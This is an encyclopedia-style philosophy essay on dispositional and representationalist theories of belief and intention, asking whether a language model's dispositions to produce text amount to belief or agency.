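# Dispositional theories of belief and intention, and whether a language model's dispositions to speak make it an agent

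## What is a disposition, and what is a language model disposed to do?

According to dispositional theories of belief and intention, to believe that it is raining is to be prone to act, reason and perhaps feel in certain ways, such as taking an umbrella or expecting wet streets. Gilbert Ryle gave the classic statement of this idea in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). For decades, philosophers tested it on people, animals and simple machines such as thermostats. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a harder test case. They respond to almost any sentence with a fitting one, so they have an enormous number of dispositions to speak, but philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, they are disposed to do.

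### Fragile glasses and proud heroines

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass, for example, tends to break when something strikes it. The blow is the triggering condition, and philosophers call the breaking the manifestation. A glass that never breaks can still be fragile, because "fragile" describes what would happen if something struck it.

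That suggests a simple definition, on which an object has a disposition just when it would produce the manifestation if the triggering condition occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the cases that have led many philosophers to amend or abandon this definition. A fragile glass packed in thick padding would survive being struck, but most people would say it is still fragile. The padding *masks* the disposition by blocking the process that normally leads from the blow to the breaking. The definition can also attribute a disposition to an object that lacks it. A tap does not break a styrofoam dish, but the philosopher David Lewis imagined a hater of styrofoam within earshot who tears the dish apart on hearing the tap. That dish would end up in pieces if it were tapped, though it is no more fragile than any other styrofoam dish.

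The usual repair is to add the clause "other things being equal", so that a fragile glass is one that would break if struck in standard conditions, which exclude padding. Critics object that no one has specified the standard conditions, and that until someone does, the definition amounts to the trivial claim that the glass would break unless it didn't. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose instead that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of all the fully detailed situations in which something strikes it. A packed glass can meet this condition, since many of those situations involve no padding. The account also allows for degrees of fragility, because a champagne flute would break in more of the situations than a tumbler. Its weak point is the counting, since there are infinitely many situations and some seem to deserve more weight than others.

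Ryle called brittleness a *single-track* disposition, meaning that its manifestations are nearly all alike, though a glass can break from twisting or shaking as well as from a blow. He put a pipe-smoker's habit in the same class. A hard object, by contrast, resists denting, but it also makes a sharp sound when struck, bounces a rubber ball and hurts a shin that hits it. Ryle thought that the more interesting traits of people show themselves in far more varied ways still. He observed that to show the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to describe her actions, words, thoughts and feelings in a great many situations, because there was no one thing that her kind of pride made her do. Such a trait is a *multi-track* disposition, one that shows itself in many different ways in different circumstances, and Ryle held that belief is multi-track too.

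### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Belief, desire and intention are *propositional attitudes*, which are stances that someone takes toward a claim or a possible state of affairs, called the attitude's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. If Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and other people doubt it or believe it, their attitudes all have the same content.

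The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that philosophers commonly sort these states by their direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, and if it doesn't, the believer has made a mistake. Desire has the opposite direction of fit. A farmer who wants rain in a drought has made no mistake, and the weather would have to change to match the desire. Intention has the same direction of fit as desire, but a person who intends to do something has also, roughly, settled on doing it. These attitudes explain actions jointly. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. Her walk would make no sense if she didn't want a beer or if she believed the beer was in the cellar.

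At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, and he still believes this on days when he doesn't think about ties. A standing belief like his differs from a readiness to form a belief. In another example from the encyclopedia, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites. Before reading this, Kai was ready to believe it but did not believe it yet and could not have told anyone. Afterwards Kai believed it, even during several days of thinking about other things. Standing beliefs and readiness to believe are both dispositions, but Harry needs only a reminder to bring his belief to mind, whereas Kai needed evidence to form one.

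The boundary between what a person believes and what they could work out is unclear when a claim follows immediately from things they already accept. Nearly everyone who knows that there are eight planets would agree that there are fewer than eleven, even if they had never considered it. Some philosophers call this an implicit belief because the person can derive it quickly. But quickness is a matter of degree, so this criterion doesn't sharply separate implicit beliefs from claims a person could merely work out.

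### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text and returns probabilities for what comes next. The text is divided into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the prompt "The cat sat on the", after which a model assigns some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers and revises the lists over many layers. In each layer, the list for a token takes in information from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how the lists are revised. The weights do not change after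 training, so the same text yields the same probabilities each time, apart from small rounding differences.

Separate software turns the function's output into text. It picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, perhaps thousands of times for a long answer. Engineers call this step *sampling*. It usually involves chance, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

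Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model text, often trillions of words of it, and adjust the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues texts plausibly but is poor at conversation. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well produce a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions come in lists. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies. This turns it into an assistant, which answers the question and mostly keeps to norms such as honesty and harmlessness. Many recent assistants have also been trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against concluding from this history that all a language model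 does is predict tokens. Prediction was the target that shaped the weights in pretraining, but that doesn't make it a complete description of what the trained network does, and the later stage trains for other things.

People usually interact with a product rather than a bare model. A product such as ChatGPT combines a model with standing instructions that precede the user's words, sampling settings and filters, and often a search engine or a memory of earlier conversations. The product and the bare model can have different dispositions. An airline's chatbot may say it can only discuss bookings when asked for a country's capital, although the same model would name the capital without the airline's instructions. The instructions keep the model from showing its disposition to answer, rather as padding keeps a fragile glass from breaking. A search engine can also help a product correctly answer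 questions that the bare model would get wrong.

### The capital of France

Suppose that an assistant model, running outside any product and without writing out any reasoning first, receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and assigns a probability of 0.98 to "Paris" as the first token of its reply. This is a disposition in the plain sense. The triggering condition is that exact text, the manifestation is the word "Paris", and the model has the disposition even if nobody ever types the question. It is about as single-track as a disposition can be. Millière and Buckner give a similar example, a model's learned tendency to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the".

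If we draw 100 independent replies, we should expect 98 of them to begin with "Paris", and in about 95 per cent of such batches the count will be between 96 and 100. The probability that all 100 begin with "Paris" is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so most batches contain at least one reply that begins some other way. On Manley and Wasserman's account, the model can have the disposition despite a few exceptions, just as a glass can be fragile even if padding would keep it from breaking in a few cases.

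These figures assume a temperature of 1, at which the software samples directly from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the remaining 0.02 all belonged to one rival token, a temperature of 2 would lower the probability of "Paris" to 0.875 and a temperature of 0.5 would raise it above 0.999, without any change to the model's weights.

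Much of the missing 0.02 may belong to the token "The", as the opening of "The capital of France is Paris", which is the same answer in more words, so the 0.02 shouldn't be read as doubt. The 0.98 isn't a degree of belief either, because it concerns which piece of text comes next rather than whether a claim is true. Philosophers often measure degrees of belief by bets. For example, someone who is 75% confident that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise. Keeling and Street, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, argue that there is no reliable method for getting from token probabilities to degrees of belief.

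Rewording the question gives the function a different input, and so a new set of probabilities. "Name the French capital" might yield 0.97 for "Paris". "France's capital is Lyon, right?" might yield far less, if only because "No" is now a natural first word. The definition of a language model doesn't require its answers to two paraphrases to agree. Training may make them agree, but only testing can show whether it has. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that superficial changes of phrasing can make a model's performance collapse. One of their examples, from 2023 and about models that have long since been surpassed, is failure on variants of the old riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. This raises the counting problem in a practical form. Repeating one prompt is easy, but a disposition to give Paris as the capital of France should cover all the ways of asking, in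 all sorts of conversations, and the tester has to decide which of these matter and how much.

A single "Paris" is therefore weak evidence, since a model that assigns the word a probability of 0.98 is only about twice as likely to produce it on one try as a model that assigns it 0.5. Ten out of ten would favour the 0.98 model by more than 800 to 1. But even ten thousand repetitions of the same prompt would test only one track of the disposition. Ryle argued that to tell whether a soldier's bull's-eye was skill or luck, we should look at his further shots, including shots in a stronger wind or at a moving target, and at the advice he gives his neighbour. He also noted that nobody calls a parrot logical for squawking "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises. Similar tests for a model would include asking which country a traveller enters on landing in Paris, or having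 a user keep insisting on Lyon. Failures can mislead too, because an odd format or a confusing instruction may mask what a model can otherwise do.

Some high probabilities also depend on information supplied in the conversation. If a user tells the model that Orrin is the capital of Veldania, an invented country, and then asks for Veldania's capital, the model will probably give "Orrin" a probability near 1, as it did "Paris". But before the conversation it had no tendency to name Orrin, only a general tendency to use information in the prompt, like Kai before opening the page on snails. Asking both questions again in a new conversation, without the statement about Orrin, distinguishes the two cases.

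Tests like these can show how rich a model's dispositions to speak are, but they only measure text produced in response to text. Philosophers have usually tied belief to action of every kind, and intention even more closely. Ryle described a skater who keeps declaring that the ice will bear his weight, yet stays at the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. His conduct shows that he doubts it. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory of belief and desire appeals to some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, and they leave open whether language models have the dispositions to act. Unless its text operates other software, a language model does little besides produce words. Either producing words can be enough for belief and intention, or a model can talk sensibly about a subject without believing anything about it.

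## Which dispositions add up to a belief?

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle discussed a more consistent skater than the one who calls the ice safe but keeps off it. This skater believes that the ice is dangerously thin, and Ryle described the belief by listing what the man is prone to do. He readily tells himself and others that the ice is thin, agrees with anyone who says so, objects to anyone who denies it, and draws consequences from it. He is also prone to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell on possible disasters and to warn other skaters.

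The items on this list fall under saying, inferring, acting, imagining and feeling. Telling, agreeing, objecting and warning are speech, but about half the list is not. The skater can draw conclusions and picture disasters in silence, and a mute skater could still shudder and keep to the edge. Ryle didn't specify how many of these tendencies a believer needs, or whether any is essential. Other dispositional accounts, some older than his, differ mostly over those two points.

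### Belief as readiness to act

The oldest accounts define belief in terms of action. Engel (2005) traces the idea to Alexander Bain, who defined belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act", and to Charles Sanders Peirce, who heard this definition at a discussion group called the Metaphysical Club and regarded pragmatism as little more than a corollary of it. R. B. Braithwaite gave the idea a stricter form in a paper of 1932–33, where a person believes that p if she entertains p (has it in mind) and is disposed to act as if p were true. The first condition suits beliefs that someone is thinking about at the moment, but it would have to be dropped for the account to cover standing beliefs, such as Harry's opinion of plaid ties.

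Acting as if p were true amounts to using p as a premise in deciding what to do. H. H. Price, in his lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, asked why only practical reasoning should count, since people use their beliefs as premises in all kinds of inference. A historian who decides that a letter is a forgery will revise her view of its supposed author before she does anything about it.

In 1990, the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus defended an action-based account of belief. As Mark Richard summarises it in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible* (2013), to believe that a state of affairs obtains is to be prone to act in ways that would be appropriate if it did, given one's circumstances, wants and needs. Marcus was arguing against philosophers who equate believing something with assenting to a sentence, aloud or inwardly. She pointed out that animals and small children believe things and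 make choices, and that there is no good reason to suppose they use sentences to do so. An adult's assent to a sentence can also conflict with the rest of their conduct. A woman who says she loves her partner but treats her badly is irrational, though she may have made no mistake in logic. For Marcus, rationality required a person's words, choices and treatment of others to fit together, so words were only part of the evidence about what someone believed.

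Marcus concluded from this that nobody can believe something impossible. Someone who miscalculates may sincerely assent to "3 × 17 = 61", but no behaviour would be appropriate if that were true, because it could not be true. In her last paper on the subject, however, she presented this conclusion as a proposal for revising the concept of belief. Richard thinks that even a creature without language can believe something impossible. He adapts the fable of the dog that sees its reflection in a stream. His dog habitually puts down what it is carrying, fetches a second piece of meat and carries off both. It now puts its meat down on a plank so that it can fetch the piece it sees in the water, which is the same piece. The dog has planned something impossible without assenting to anything.

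### The trouble with desires

An account like Marcus's has to allow for what a person wants. Peter Geach observed in *Mental Acts* (1957) that Samuel Johnson, doing penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter, may have stood bareheaded waiting for a shower to fall. Only someone who knew that Johnson wanted to do penance would see this as the behaviour of a man who expected rain. In the same year Roderick Chisholm turned the point into a general objection. A belief leads to particular behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and desires. A definition of belief in terms of behaviour must therefore either be false of people with unusual desires or mention desires, which are as mental as the beliefs being defined.

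People with different beliefs can act the same way if their desires also differ. Suppose that people carry an umbrella whenever the probability they give to rain, multiplied by how much they mind a soaking, exceeds the nuisance of carrying it. Ann is 80% sure of rain and minds a soaking at 10 units, which makes 8. Bea is 40% sure and minds it at 20, which also makes 8. Whatever the nuisance, they will make the same choice, so we can't tell from it that Ann expects rain and Bea doesn't. If we offered each of them an even bet on rain, Ann would take it and Bea would refuse. But this test relies on a further assumption about desires, namely that both want the money, and want it as much on a wet day as on a dry one.

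Robert Stalnaker responded in *Inquiry* (1984) by defining belief and desire together. On his account, a person desires P when they are prone to do things that would generally lead to P if everything they believe were true. A person believes P when they are prone to do things that would generally get them what they want if P were true along with the rest of their beliefs. Johnson fits this definition of belief, just as the man with the umbrella does, because standing bareheaded would satisfy Johnson's desire if rain were on its way.

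Stalnaker saw that the two definitions allow too many interpretations, because we can credit a person with an absurd belief as long as we add a desire that compensates for it. He therefore also required that beliefs be states that, under normal conditions, arise from the facts they are about. His definitions also have a problem with mathematics that mirrors Marcus's. 3 × 17 is 51 in every possible situation, so adding this to the "if" clause changes nothing, and anyone who believes anything counts as believing it. Stalnaker accepted this and argued that people who make arithmetic mistakes do not know what the symbols express.

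Another way to avoid the circle, which David Lewis took from the logician Frank Ramsey, is to replace the mental words with variables. In the umbrella case, we could say that there are two states, x and y, such that dark clouds tend to produce x, memories of a soaking tend to produce y, and x and y together make a person take an umbrella though neither does so alone. This describes a belief and a desire without using either word, and a full version would cover all of someone's mental states at once. But we can tell which state is the belief only from the clouds and the soakings. If we delete them and keep only the effects, as a strict dispositionalist would, x and y become interchangeable. The many other effects in a full version might distinguish them, but nobody has written one out.

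### Beer in the fridge

Eric Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, accepts Chisholm's point and gives up on defining belief in non-mental terms. He wants to know when it is right to describe a person as having a particular belief, and he can answer that while mentioning the person's other beliefs and desires.

Schwitzgebel's account is built on stereotypes, which are clusters of properties people tend to associate with a kind of thing. Tigers are stereotypically striped and four-legged, though a three-legged white tiger is still a tiger. A *dispositional stereotype* is a cluster of dispositions. The one for being hot-tempered includes flaring up at small provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight. In his view, to believe that P is simply to match the dispositional stereotype for that belief closely enough and in the respects that matter. In a 2012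 paper, he extends this treatment to all attitudes, including intention and desire.

His standard example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge, and he divides its dispositions into three kinds. Behavioural dispositions include saying that there is beer, going to the fridge when one wants a beer and offering beer to a thirsty guest. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as saying "there's beer in my fridge" silently to oneself or feeling surprise on finding none. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, for example to conclude that there is beer in the house. Whether a person has the belief depends on how many of these dispositions they have and how central those are to the stereotype, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

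How close the match must be depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but is unsure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We might say that she believes it if we want to predict her score in a quiz on dates, but hesitate if we want to know what she understands about the settlement of America, even though her state of mind is the same in both cases.

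Some failures to match don't count against a belief. Joe, who is stingy, keeps quiet about his beer when guests arrive, and he would also keep quiet if speaking would set off a bomb. These circumstances excuse his silence, so he still believes he has beer, just as a glass is still fragile when padding keeps it from breaking. Schwitzgebel admits that no rule separates excused failures from real ones, but he suggests asking whether similar failures are likely in other situations. Without the bomb, Joe would again act like someone who believes there is beer in his fridge. If he understood the question and sincerely denied having any, we should expect other failures too, perhaps going out to buy some.

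Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that the beer example makes stereotypes look far more common than they are. Most people who learn that there is beer in the fridge behave in similar ways because they want similar things, but a strict teetotaller might rush to throw it out. Other beliefs affect action all the time without producing any typical behaviour. Someone who notices that it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed or go back to sleep, and at an airport or on a battlefield may do neither. Some beliefs, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, have hardly any connection to action. The only disposition Moore and Botterill can find in that belief's stereotype is a disposition to say so when one wants to be informative. They compare Schwitzgebel's account to defining the distance between two towns by how long the trip takes, with a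 separate entry for each means of transport and an exemption for people with a limp. In their view a belief is a piece of information that inclines people to act only in combination with other states of mind, which is how Socrates could believe that there was hemlock in the cup and still drink it.

The point about Napoleon seems overstated. Someone who believes that he died on St Helena would also be puzzled by a plaque in Paris marking the room where he died, would infer that he died on an island, and would notice the mistake in a novel that had him die in battle. That is a reasonably full profile on an account that includes inferences and feelings, though nearly all of it is speech and thought. The 6.30 example is harder to answer. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, accepts that no finite list covers the relevant dispositions. A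 woman who finds plaid dungarees hideous normally refuses to wear them, but she might wear them to repel a suitor, and being disposed to do that is part of finding them hideous. By the same reasoning, the stereotype for believing that it is 6.30 covers what a person with any given desires would do if it were 6.30. This is very nearly Stalnaker's definition with inferences and feelings added. Owens (2014), who also defends a dispositional account that includes conscious experience, accepts the consequence and matches people against whole psychological profiles instead of giving each belief its own stereotype.

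### Does a believer have to feel anything?

Marcus's and Stalnaker's definitions are *narrow* because they leave out conscious experience. A narrow account can include cognitive dispositions, provided it explains the resulting mental states in terms of further behaviour. *Wide* accounts also include phenomenal dispositions. Schwitzgebel gives a wide account, and he reads Ryle as an inconsistent supporter of this approach, since Ryle wrote of silent conversations with oneself and tunes running in one's head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Declan Smithies goes further and holds that believing something just is feeling conviction about it or being disposed to feel it.

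Hilary Putnam posed the classic difficulty for narrow accounts in 1963. He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain as other people do but have trained themselves never to wince, groan or cry out. If pain were a disposition to such behaviour, they would have no pain. Beliefs can be hidden just as well. The encyclopedia's example is a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks that Stalin's purges are wrong and tells no one. A defender of a narrow account can answer that the Muscovite is still disposed to speak, and would do so if it were safe. The same answer might work for the super-spartans, who would presumably groan if they gave up their ideals.

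It doesn't work for the "weather watchers" that Galen Strawson described in 1994. These creatures have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature incapable of acting on them. No change of circumstances would bring out the behaviour unless it turned them into a different kind of creature. Schwitzgebel argues that a wide account can handle them, because they have the experiences and draw the inferences that go with belief, and their incapacity excuses the missing behaviour. If they lacked those experiences and inferences too, there would be no reason to call them believers.

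The opposite case, in which the behaviour is complete but there is no experience, divides people. Schwitzgebel thinks intuitions are clearer when there is experience but it doesn't match the behaviour. If a man mocks plaid dungarees and refuses to wear them, yet feels a secret thrill whenever he sees a pair, few people would say without qualification that he finds them hideous. Schwitzgebel also argues that people want to know what their friends believe partly to predict what they will do, and partly because they care what their friends are privately thinking and feeling. He concludes that a being with no consciousness could at most be a borderline believer. But he has no strong objection to a narrower account that leaves out consciousness, and he has introduced the term "belief*" for the dispositional profile without it.

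So the choice between narrow and wide accounts depends more on what someone wants to use the word "belief" for than on any discovery about minds. The weather watchers count against the claim that behaviour is necessary for belief, but they don't show that experience is necessary, since their inferences might be enough to make them believers.

### People who half believe

Matching a stereotype is a matter of degree, so dispositional accounts allow for people who neither quite believe something nor quite fail to believe it. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Ellen, who took Spanish for four years at school. She readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, and she would defend that rule in a debate about grammar, even though she correctly makes words like "anarquista" masculine when she is talking about a man.

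Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana, but she usually denies it sincerely. Over lunch she criticizes a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter takes drugs. But when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she feels afraid and sees through his excuses. In some moods she would admit to her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back. If her belief changes with the situation, Schwitzgebel asks, what does she believe on a busy afternoon at work, when she isn't thinking about her son?

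Neither woman is merely unsure. A person who is 60% confident hedges every time the subject comes up, whereas Geraldine is quite confident at lunch and quite confident of the opposite at two in the morning. A single number can't describe her confidence. Sensible people can be in a similar state when their words conflict with their other reactions. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon who know how strong the glass is and sincerely say that they are in no danger, but whose unconsidered behaviour suggests they believe they are.

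Schwitzgebel advises us to describe which dispositions the person has and which are missing, and then stop. On his view, once we know everything Geraldine would say, do, conclude and feel, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

### Beliefs as the best interpretation

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett reached a similar position in a different way. Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a stranger who spoke a completely unknown language. The interpreter would have to work out what the stranger meant, believed and wanted all at once, by looking for a combination that made sense of what the stranger said in the circumstances. For Davidson, having beliefs means being a creature that could in principle be interpreted this way.

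Dennett distinguished three ways to predict behaviour. We can predict a diver's path from the laws of physics, and a jogger's rising pulse from what hearts are for. It is far easier to predict that Heddy will board up her windows, stock up on food and make certain phone calls if we suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming, wants to protect her house and will act rationally. Dennett called this third approach the *intentional stance*. In his view, a system believes that P if its behaviour follows a pattern that we can capture efficiently by attributing that belief to it. He was willing to apply this test even to a thermostat.

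Both views are forms of *interpretationism*, on which a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as rational. A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel can take one belief at a time and ask how well a person fits its profile. An interpretationist assigns beliefs and desires together, so the method already takes account of Geach's point about Johnson and the rain. Dennett and Davidson also restrict the evidence to what an observer could in principle detect, which puts them on the narrow side. The two approaches leave different things unsettled. If everything Ann ever did, including her bets, fitted both the hypothesis that she expects rain and the hypothesis that she merely hates getting wet, Dennett and Davidson would say there may be no fact about which is correct. Geraldine's case is different because no single description fits everything she does.

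Still, dispositionalists and interpretationists agree that having a belief doesn't depend on having a particular internal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic activist. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head. Both camps would say so whatever a surgeon later found there. Schwitzgebel calls such views *superficial*, without meaning it as a criticism. Purely behavioural versions imply that a solid lump of balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow always acted and reacted exactly as a believer does.

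### Belief as a stored representation

Most philosophers of mind think that what is in Rudolfo's head does matter. According to *representationalism*, he believes that a field goal is worth three points only if he has an internal state that represents that fact and plays the right causal role. For example, he must be able to use it when he reasons about the score or decides whether his team should kick. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view, thought these representations were sentences in an inborn "language of thought". Others think some of them are more like maps.

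Fodor's main argument is based on how thoughts are related. Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger. We should expect this if thoughts are representations with parts that can change places, as the words in a sentence can. A disposition doesn't have parts in any obvious sense. Representations would also explain why people can hope, doubt or fear the very thing they believe, since each attitude could be a different relation to the same representation.

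Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, add experiments to this case. In a study from the 1950s, people who had to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack were much faster and made fewer errors than people who were asked for the same cards, described as those that were neither diamonds nor hearts. The extra work of handling two negations would explain the delay if the second group held its task in mind in a form that contained them. In a more recent experiment, people saw the sentence "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", followed by a 3 that flashed by too fast for them to notice. They then responded faster to an 8. When an 8 was flashed instead, they did not respond faster to a 3, as expected if the mind were applying a rule of logic to the form of the sentence.

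Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also disagree with Schwitzgebel's view that Geraldine is between believing and not believing. They hold that she has stored two contradictory beliefs in separate places, and that different situations activate different ones. At lunch, talk of teenagers and drugs activates both. The clash is unpleasant, and she relieves the discomfort by being hard on her friend. This explanation draws on the psychology of cognitive dissonance. In the field's most famous experiment, from 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs for no purpose and then asked them to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those who received a dollar for the lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received twenty. On the standard explanation, twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie, but people who had lied for a dollar could keep a good opinion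 of themselves only by deciding that they hadn't really lied. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this reflects a law about how beliefs change, and they object that merely listing Geraldine's dispositions doesn't explain why she has that odd combination.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, answers that representationalists commit themselves to far more machinery than anyone has found. It is unclear whether someone who knows the number of planets has also stored the claim that there are fewer than eleven, which of many nearly equivalent representations produced a given action, or when a slowly fading memory stops being a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat the question about planets as empirical. Other things being equal, a stored belief should be quicker to use than one that has to be worked out. They concede that other things often aren't equal,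 since recalling an old password may take longer than working out something one has never considered. As for fading memories, a representation can remain stored while becoming harder to retrieve.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's most general objection is that dispositions don't cause anything on their own. A fragile glass doesn't break until something strikes it. Likewise, they argue, a disposition to fetch beer produces no action until a mental event triggers it, and the natural candidate for that event is the activation of a representation. Schwitzgebel points out that "the glass broke because it was fragile" is still a good explanation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that this explanation, like "he has no debts because he is conscientious", helps us predict and understand, but they deny that it reveals a mechanism.

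The most conciliatory reply, which Schwitzgebel sets out in *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), is that the two views may not seriously conflict. People may get the dispositions that make up a belief by manipulating representations, as a glass gets its fragility from its molecular structure. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this concedes their point. If representations explain everything distinctive about belief, they argue, then beliefs are representations, just as water turned out to be H₂O. Schwitzgebel responds by imagining two friends, Trina, who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan, who acts, reasons and feels exactly as she does but has a different internal architecture. Suppose we say that Jordan "schmelieves" it instead. Schwitzgebel argues that we would soon want a word for what the two have in common, and that we would use it almost everywhere we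 now use "believe", including for new acquaintances whose architecture we know nothing about.

The card-sorting and number experiments are good evidence about how human beings come to have their dispositions, but they are not evidence that a creature built differently could not have the same ones. A representationalist who refuses to call Jordan a believer needs another argument. Representationalists do, however, offer an explanation of why the dispositions go together, which a list of them does not provide. Talk of belief is useful, as Schwitzgebel himself says, because people who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have many of the others. If one stored representation leads a man both to say that there is beer in the fridge and to go there when he wants a beer, his saying so is good evidence of where he will go. If a creature's speech had a separate source from its other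 actions, the same words would be much weaker evidence of what it would do.

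## Can an intention be a disposition to act?

Nora lives in Sheffield and has a meeting in Leeds at nine tomorrow morning. This evening she decides to catch the 7:00 train, sets her alarm for six and goes to bed. She believes that the train leaves at 7:00, wants to be at the meeting, and intends to catch the train. If her belief is a set of dispositions, her intention may also be a disposition, and the obvious candidate is a disposition to catch the train.

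### Two kinds of list

Desire and intention have the opposite direction of fit from belief. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list but he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change the word.

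In 1987 Michael Smith restated this contrast in terms of dispositions. A belief that p tends to disappear when the believer perceives that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to make p true. If Nora reads on a notice that the train leaves at 6:50, she stops believing that it leaves at 7:00. But when she notices at 6:40 that she isn't on the train yet, she still intends to be on it, and she walks faster. Desire and intention are both *stances toward action*, mental states that incline a person to bring something about.

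Schwitzgebel doubts that this line is always sharp. He once had a nineteen-year-old neighbour who owned an expensive pickup truck but couldn't afford a four-year university. Suppose the young man's whole way of life showed that he put the truck first. He would then believe that the truck mattered more than the education, and he would also want it more and value it more. Nearly the same dispositions would make all three descriptions true. That seems right for opinions about what is worth having, but it is less plausible for Nora's belief about the timetable, which she shares with people who aren't thinking of going to Leeds.

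### Habits, reflexes and forecasts

People are disposed to do many things they don't intend to do. Nora is disposed to bite her nails in meetings, to blink when wind hits her face, and to fall asleep on early trains. Because she knows she falls asleep on early trains, she can tell a friend "I'll be asleep by Wakefield" without intending to sleep.

That remark also shows why someone can say "I will" without intending to act. Anscombe noted that someone who says "I am going to fail this exam" is usually estimating their chances, but could be announcing a plan. A forecast rests on evidence about what will happen, while an intention rests on reasons for making it happen. In *We don't torture*, Holton (2017) gives the example of George W. Bush and Barack Obama, who both announced "We don't torture", Bush as a statement of fact and Obama as a statement of resolve. Someone can also say "I will"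 insincerely, as Nora would if she said "I'll be on the 7:00" merely to end a phone call.

The simple account also fails because people can intend things they are not disposed to achieve. A novice at darts may intend to hit the bullseye and nearly always miss. A person may also do what they intended without acting on the intention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a person who intends to skip breakfast does skip it, but only because she forgets about it.

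Stalnaker defines desiring something as being disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This avoids some of these problems. The novice aims where he thinks he should, and Nora doesn't take off her gloves in order to bite her nails. But it defines desire, not intention, and at six in the morning Nora also wants to stay in bed. In *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, Alonso (2024) describes someone who wants to see the new Scorsese film tonight and knows where it is showing, but stays at home with a novel while still wanting to see it. There need not be anything wrong with the desire. Someone who intended to see the film, and still intended to when the time came, would normally at least have tried to go.

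### What a plan is for

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman (1987) explained what an intention adds by asking why people settle things in advance when they could decide at the time. One reason is that thinking takes time, and people often have little of it when they need to act. The other is that they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. By choosing her train in the evening, Nora avoids comparing timetables at dawn, and a colleague in Leeds knows when to meet her.

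In Bratman's account, an intention plays several connected roles. It controls conduct, so when Nora sees that it is six o'clock, she normally gets up, or at least tries to. It resists reconsideration, so she doesn't lie awake at midnight wondering again which train to take. It prompts reasoning about means, such as how to reach the station. And it rules out incompatible plans, so she turns down a breakfast invitation in Sheffield without weighing its merits. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* compares this last role to a filter on the options a person needs to consider.

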